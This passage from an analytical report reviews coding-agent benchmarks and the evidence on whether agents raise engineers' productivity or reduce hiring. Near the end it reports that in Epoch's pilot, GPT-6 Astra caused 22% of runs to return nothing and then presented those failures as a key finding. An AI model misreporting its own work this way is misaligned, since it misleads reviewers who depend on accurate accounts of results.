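| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 44.4% | 56.9% |

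The first column makes the agents look worse than they are. In 22 of the tasks the user raises a second issue later, so an agent could solve at most about 69% in one turn. The ranking also depends on how long the conversation lasts. Fable 5.1 was the best agent after one turn, while Astra was among the worst at that point but finished first, by one task.

To measure the cost of an unclear user, Wu and colleagues ran four agents on the 50 single-issue tasks twice, once with the changing user and once with a user who was always clear and always right about the cause. Their score rewards quick solutions. If an agent solves a task on turn k of a possible K, it earns

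(K + 1 − k) / K

and it earns nothing if it never solves the task. With five turns allowed, a solution on the first turn is worth 1.0 and one on the third is worth 0.6.

| Agent | Score, clear and correct user | Score, realistic user | Average turns, clear user | Average turns, realistic user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | 2.54 | 2.92 |
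| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | 2.58 | 2.88 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | 3.46 | 3.25 |

With vague or mistaken users, three of the agents did worse by less than half a turn and Kimi K3 did slightly better, which suggests that much of the difference is noise. Unclear wording seems to be a fairly small problem as long as the user stays to answer, but it is a bigger problem when the user sends one message and comes back an hour later.

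The simulated user is also unusually well informed, because it bases its comments partly on the hidden test results. A real user who overlooks a remaining fault will accept the patch. The same agents would therefore probably score lower after eight turns with ordinary users.

### A user who edits the code at the same time

Users edit code as well as sending messages. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that 59% of the recorded coding sessions they analysed contained code changes by the user. They then tested what happens when such a change conflicts with the task.

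In the pylint task described earlier, the agent had to make the program recognise the tag `???`. In an invented example, the user opens the same file while the agent is working and changes the pattern to accept only letters after the comment sign, with a message about tidying it up. The edit is small and looks sensible, but the bug can't be fixed while it remains. Tan and colleagues used a separate AI agent to write edits like this, about seven lines long on average. They kept an edit only if it made the hidden tests fail even with the reference solution applied. The edit arrived with a message when the agent reached the relevant code, and could arrive up to three times.

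Nine models attempted 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times in each condition. All nine did worse with the conflicting edits, by 7.7 points on average. These are six of them:

| Model | Working alone | With conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
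| Qwen3-Coder | 57.2% | 40.7% |

MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max look equally good when they work alone, but M2.7's score drops almost three times as much when they are interrupted. The interruption itself did little harm, since the average score of seven of the models changed by only 0.1 points when they received small edits that pointed in the right direction.

In 63% of the failures that Tan and colleagues examined, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. It's debatable whether this shows inability, because in many situations a good colleague wouldn't overwrite the user's deliberate changes. A person would have asked the user, but these agents worked only through a command line. Deference to the message that came with the edit can't be the whole explanation, because four models also did worse, by 1.0 to 9.5 points, when the edit appeared without any message. Opus 4.8 rarely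 left the conflicting code in place. It most often failed by replacing the code with something else that was wrong, which is closer to an ordinary programming error.

The strongest models were less secure on longer tasks. On 25 DeepSWE tasks with two runs each, Opus 4.8 fell from 56% to 46% and GPT-5.5 from 64% to 56%. These drops are only five and four runs, respectively. All these models are older now, so current agents may do better.

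### Returning to an unfinished task

Engineers often leave one task half done, work on another, and come back. *Switch-SWE* (2026) measures how well agents do this, using 200 tasks from 19 Python repositories. Each session has two versions, one where the agent works on the task without interruption and one where it also works on several other unfinished tasks from the same repository before returning to the first. Every task keeps its own copy of the code, so the earlier edits are still there when the agent comes back. Only the final patch for the first task is scored.

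The solve rates of seven agents fell by an average of 11.5 points when they had to switch, with losses from 6.0 to 15.0 points. The code is intact, so the agents must be losing track of something else, presumably the requirements or what they had already tried. The harness may have cut these from the model's context during the longer session.

The researchers added a module to the OpenCode harness that raised the success rate in the interrupted sessions by 5.5 to 15.5 points, depending on the model, which is about as much as the agents lost by switching. The module might also help in uninterrupted sessions, in which case it wouldn't remove the loss from switching itself. The same models did much better with a different harness, so this loss is weak evidence that the models themselves are limited. Users can avoid most of the problem by starting a separate session for each task.

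### Agents that share the work

*CooperBench* (2026) tests whether two agents can build two features at the same time, using 600 tasks from 12 software libraries in four languages. Each agent could build its feature on its own, but the two features may conflict if the agents don't coordinate. For example, both might need to change the same function in different ways. Expert-written tests check the result.

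In a January 2026 benchmark, coordination made the agents less successful, an effect the researchers call the "curse of coordination". The size of the effect in the newest models is unclear because the benchmark predates them. The agents' failure to coordinate doesn't show that they couldn't write the features, and a team that puts correctness ahead of speed can give both features to one agent.

*SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) makes cooperation harder to avoid. Earlier systems gave agents roles, such as programmer and reviewer, but let them share information freely. Here, several agents represent different owners, and each has evidence and permissions that the others lack, so none can take over the whole task. The agents get no credit for cooperating unless the final patch meets SWE-bench's standard.

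### Are simulated people good stand-ins for real ones?

Most of these experiments use AI models to play the people, and real people may behave differently. Wu and colleagues cite several studies on this, including one by Seshadri and colleagues whose title calls simulated users "unreliable proxies for human users". The personality chosen for a simulated user can substantially change an agent's score. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), another benchmark with a simulated user, reviews similar warnings that such users can be too cooperative and too alike in style, and can inflate agents' success.

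If simulated people are more helpful than real ones, even the low scores on SWE-CoWork overstate how well agents would do with real colleagues. *CoworkerBench* reports the same bias in its office simulation, where colleagues may be more patient than real people and the AI judge's mistakes tended to be lenient. But simulated colleagues can also be too difficult. Those in SWE-CoWork know only part of the answer and sometimes put off answering the agent, whereas a real colleague might come back with the answer unprompted or point out that the agent had misunderstood. Having human engineers attempt the same assignments would show how much of the difficulty comes from the scenario.

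For *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), people rated whether the simulated user stayed faithful to the facts, its goal and its surroundings. It did so perfectly in 97.5% of conversations, and in 82.5% without a step that revised its messages. This shows that the simulated user follows its script, which is necessary but doesn't ensure that it behaves like a real customer.

UserSWE has a second AI model review each verdict on the agent's work, along with the simulated user's next message, before either takes effect. The reviewer rewrote 40.9% of them overall. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of those it reviewed, and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's objections were to verdicts that lacked evidence, while about 41% of Opus 5's were to messages that broke the rules for the simulated user. A benchmark without such a check may contain many similar mistakes.

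Recorded sessions can also make simulated users more realistic. SWE-Together replays a real user's messages in their original order and decides only when to send them, so the messages may not suit an agent that takes a different approach from the one in the recording. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) instead writes new replies based on the recorded user's intentions, which fit the conversation better but are no longer a real person's words. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) assigns its simulated user different roles, which lets researchers see how far a result depends on the kind of user.

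A different simulated user could therefore reverse small differences between agents in these benchmarks. SWE-CoWork's main result is more reliable than those differences, because GPT-6 Astra completed no more assignments when it had every requirement in advance and didn't need to get them from simulated colleagues.

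## Do agents reduce the need for engineers?

Agents speed up coding, but there is little evidence so far that they reduce the number of engineers companies need. In a study of 718 firms, adopting agents raised the amount of code by 20 to 30%, but the researchers detected no change in finished software or jobs. The data end in March 2026, before the current models came out, and AI companies report much larger effects on their own work.

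"Reducing the need for engineers" can mean three different things:

- Automating a task. An agent does a piece of work, such as repairing a test, that an engineer would otherwise have done.
- Needing fewer engineers for the same output. For example, ten engineers with agents deliver what twelve delivered without them.
- Replacing the role. Agents also decide what to build, judge whether the result is good and deal with whatever goes wrong, so the company employs nobody to do so.

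A company can automate many tasks and still need all its engineers if they spend the time saved checking the agents' work. It can also need fewer engineers per feature but hire more because it decides to build more features.

### METR's trials with developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought it was speeding them up, as Bowley notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026). The tools in that trial are now very old, so the slowdown result is out of date. The gap between the developers' impressions and the measured times is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time AI saves them.

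METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. By February 2026 it considered the data unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, gave several reasons:

- More developers refused to take part, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI.
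- Between 30 and 50% of the participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.
- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the draw ruled out AI. One finished none of those tasks.
- Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report the time a task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

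METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

A trial that leaves out the most enthusiastic developers and their most suitable tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each, so it saves 38% of the total time. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

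These are the estimates that METR (2026) still gave:

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The 18% estimate doesn't show that AI makes developers 18% more productive, though Bowley complains that people were quoting it that way. It comes from ten people, and its confidence interval includes zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates but can't tell by how much. Some of the other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Several developers said they chose different kinds of task when they had agents, or that the quality of the finished work differed, so hours saved are not the same as value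 gained.

A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated the speedup at 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted large time savings before random assignment, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, and developers presumably withheld the tasks on which they expected to save the most time.

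METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem by giving every participant AI and assigning the task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. This pilot covers only one task and has no group working without AI. The task is also unusually easy to check, since that only requires timing the script. Still, such a large gain between two models released in the same year suggests that the older trial results are a poor guide to late 2026.

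### More code, but not much more software: 718 firms

METR's trials measure individual tasks, while *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies whole companies. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' activity, and cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code submissions, assigned tasks and meetings, so Chen and Stratton could follow a change from the first saved edit to the finished feature.

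The study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted AI at different times. Suppose firm A adopts agents in January 2025 and firm B a year later. During 2025, A's monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 and B's from 100 to 107. If A's pull requests would have grown as much as B's without agents, seven of A's 30 extra pull requests would have come anyway, and the agents account for the other 23.

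This depends on early and late adopters being on similar paths before adoption. Chen and Stratton argue that they were, because when a firm adopts depends heavily on how long its security reviews, legal approval and small pilots take. That seems reasonable, although a firm with a fast legal department may be faster at other things too.

They studied the older kind of tool, coding assistants, separately from agents:

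| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and finished projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

Agents had statistically significant effects on all three measures of coding, while assistants had a significant effect only on commits. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted items closed in Jira, which many companies use to track tasks. A Jira issue is closed once the code is in use, and a Jira "epic" is a whole feature or project. Their estimates for agents rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, well below the 30% increase in code.

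One possible explanation is that the tasks got bigger, so the same number of closed issues meant more software. To test this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

Code review explains much of the gap. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes. More code for the same number of reviewers would likely lengthen waits but not necessarily increase requests for revision. The extra revisions suggest the code was also worse on average, or at least harder to approve, which fits the maintainers' refusals in METR's review of SWE-bench patches.

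The effect of agents may now be larger than this. The study counts a firm as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use the tools, which dilutes the measured effect. It also ends before the strongest current models were released. However, writing code faster with agents doesn't remove the bottleneck, because somebody still has to read the code.

### When does delegating a task save time?

As explained earlier for longer tasks, the average saving from delegating is the chance of success times the time the task takes by hand, minus the time spent checking. Counting the time spent on instructions as well gives a simple break-even rule. Delegating saves time only if

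C + R < pT

where C is the time it takes to write the instructions, R the time to review the result, T the time by hand, and p the chance that the agent's work is good enough to accept.

If an agent needs five minutes of instructions and its work takes 15 minutes to review, delegating a task takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time. For a task that takes an hour by hand, delegating saves time on average only if 20 < 60p, where p is the agent's probability of success, so the agent must succeed more than a third of the time. For a task that takes 20 minutes by hand, delegating can't save time even if the agent always succeeds.

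Larger tasks look much better under this rule, but only if review time stays the same. In practice a larger change takes longer to read. The last column below assumes that review always takes a quarter of the time the task takes by hand:

| Time by hand | Success rate needed, review takes 15 minutes | Success rate needed, review takes a quarter of T |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Never pays | 50% |
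| 30 minutes | 67% | 42% |
| 1 hour | 33% | 33% |
| 2 hours | 17% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 8% | 27% |

In the formula, p should be the chance that the reviewer accepts the work. In METR's study of maintainers, that was about 34%, although 58% of attempts passed the tests. On the one-hour task, a 58% chance saves nearly 15 minutes on average, while a 34% chance saves about 24 seconds. The study used 2025 models, and success also varies a great deal with the kind of work, so a team would do well to estimate p separately for tasks as different as fixing linting errors and fixing failures across several machines.

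The rule is a simplification that can understate or overstate the benefit of using an agent. A failed patch is often useful, because fixing it takes less time than starting again or because the agent gets it right after one comment. Agents also do small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, for which there was no T to save. But the rule leaves out the disruption of switching between tasks, and it assumes that engineers understand code as well after reading it as after writing it. That assumption is doubtful, and weaker understanding would make later changes slower.

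### How review limits the speedup

The same quantities give a ceiling on how much faster an engineer can work, since each task costs C + R, plus another T if the agent fails. With the numbers above, and eight hours spent on nothing but one-hour tasks:

| Agent's success rate | Engineer's time per task | Tasks finished in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 60 minutes | 8 |
| 60% | 44 minutes | 11 |
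| 80% | 32 minutes | 15 |
| 100% | 20 minutes | 24 |

Even an agent that never fails makes the engineer only three times as fast, because each task still takes 20 minutes of the engineer's time instead of an hour. Running ten agents at once doesn't raise this limit, because the engineer has to instruct and review all ten.

Tasks like these are only part of an engineer's job. If they fill half of a 40-hour week, doing them three times as fast shortens the week to about 27 hours, a speedup of 1.5 times. If they took no time at all, the speedup would be 2 times. A larger speedup would require an agent to take over meetings, design and planning as well, or the team to read only part of what the agent writes.

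### The cost of defects that review misses

So far the rule assumes that review catches every failure. Let m be the share of bad patches that get past the reviewer, and D the extra cost of each one, on top of doing the task again. D covers the time to trace the fault, the repair of anything it damaged, and the trouble it caused for users. The condition becomes

C + R + (1 − p)mD < pT

For the one-hour task, suppose that a missed defect costs four extra hours:

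| Share of bad patches that review misses | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 20% | 63% |

An agent with a 60% success rate saves 16 minutes per task if review catches every bad patch. It saves about six minutes if review misses one bad patch in ten, and loses about three if review misses two in ten. For billing or security code, the time lost to each missed bad patch (D) could be days, so using an agent is worthwhile only if the agent or the check on its work is very reliable.

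People's own code has defects too, so strictly D should count only the harm beyond what a person would have caused. Agents' merged pull requests needed later fixes somewhat more often than human ones, as described earlier, so D is probably not zero. A quick review lowers R but raises m, and a team under pressure to show gains from AI may make this trade-off without noticing, because the saving appears immediately and the defects appear later.

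### What AI companies report about themselves

The claim that agents already do much more than this comes mainly from the companies that build them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence for it, because METR saw internal data. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

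According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure drops to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores understated how capable Anthropic's models were or because those models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals.

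Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. METR, which took no payment for the work, saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Others can't easily weigh the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative on the grounds that it could help competitors.

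Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to that number and concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, which is doubtful because AI judges have often marked agents' code down as bloated. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google.

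The share of code that agents write is a very weak guide to how many engineers a company needs. If an agent writes 90% of the lines but an engineer still spends 20 minutes on each task, the engineer's time limits how many tasks get done. METR's estimated doubling is more relevant because it measures results, and it is far above the 12% ceiling Chen and Stratton found for ordinary firms.

Both can be right. Chen and Stratton's data include many firms where only some engineers had adopted the tools, and the data end just as the strongest evidence from Anthropic begins. AI research may also suit agents unusually well. A program can often score an experiment, much as it can time METR's training script, so R is small and few bad results go unnoticed. A new feature in a payroll system has no such score. A doubling at Anthropic is therefore good evidence of what agents can do in favourable conditions,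 but weaker evidence of what they can do at a typical software company.

### Human attention at Anthropic

Even at Anthropic, people are the bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce. About 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude come from agents waiting for a person, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, 2026).

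Anthropic employees now spend about 22% of their time managing AI agents, more than double the share a year ago, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). They also build tools to monitor the agents.

Agent hours are a poor measure of work done, since an agent can spend many hours on something nobody uses. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Wilmers and colleagues never ask whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Hochstein reads the findings through cognitive systems engineering, a field that has studied automation in safety-critical work since the 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work and adds new tasks, rather than simply reducing it. Spending a fifth of the week managing agents fits that idea well, but is also compatible with needing fewer people if each person's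 output has grown enough.

### What has happened to engineers' jobs

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of AI on the number of people who listed a firm as their employer on LinkedIn, or on the number of engineers active on Jellyfish. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in overall employment and more than 13.8% in engineering employment.

If agents raised each engineer's output by 12%, the most the output data allow, a firm could produce the same software with about 11% fewer engineers (1 − 1/1.12). The study could not have distinguished a cut of that size from no cut. Its results do make it unlikely that adopting agents caused large layoffs before March 2026, at least in these firms.

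The comparison between firms also misses anything that affects all of them together. If every software company slowed hiring in 2025 because its managers expected AI to replace junior engineers, jobs would fall equally at adopters and non-adopters, and the comparison would show no effect of AI. Total job counts would include that decline, but they are also affected by interest rates, investment and how many people companies hired during earlier booms. A fall in software jobs is therefore not by itself evidence that agents replaced engineers. Neither is a company's announcement that it is laying people off because of AI, since that is a more flattering reason than weak sales.

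The clearest change is in who gets hired. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that, since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Job postings for juniors fell especially sharply after December 2025.

These are shares of a company that tripled in size. If the technical teams grew as fast as the rest, the number of juniors doubled, for example from 21 in a group of 100 to 42 in a group of 300. The number of juniors hired each year would have fallen only if total technical hiring grew less than threefold. The figures show that new work went mostly to experienced people, but they don't show that agents displaced anybody.

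Anthropic attributes the change to AI, and the timing fits. Its hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment than on implementation, as one would expect if agents did much of the implementing. However, a famous, fast-growing company can also attract more senior applicants than it used to. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of the report, which came out shortly before Anthropic's expected stock-market listing. A company that sells agents benefits if investors believe agents replace hiring. One firm's hiring is also weak evidence for a general claim.

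Whether higher productivity reduces headcount depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. Suppose agents double what each engineer can produce. If a company's customers then want 50% more software, it needs 25% fewer engineers. If they want 150% more, it needs 25% more engineers. Anthropic has so far been closer to the second case, with increases in both code per person and technical staff. A company that maintains a finished product for a fixed set of customers is more likely to see little growth in demand, and could cut jobs even if agents raised productivity much less.

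### Could an agent take over the role?

An agent can replace an employee only if it does the whole job to the same standard. In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. Epoch then built a larger set of tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the models by the criteria it would apply to a person.

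*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria. It counts 65% as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily miss that, so it is a good example of a defect with a high D.

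In November, Epoch repeated the test with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its general capabilities index. None met the employee standard, according to Hong in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

Epoch is a research group, so most of these tasks are not software engineering, and agents are strongest at coding. The test is still relevant to engineers because the parts that went badly resemble work that engineers do and benchmarks leave out, such as deciding what is worth building and noticing when a result makes no sense. Even when a model fails a task with a score of 65%, its draft can save the employee time if correcting it is faster than producing one.

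Epoch dropped one task, chart-making, from the test and partly automated it in its daily work, because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time.
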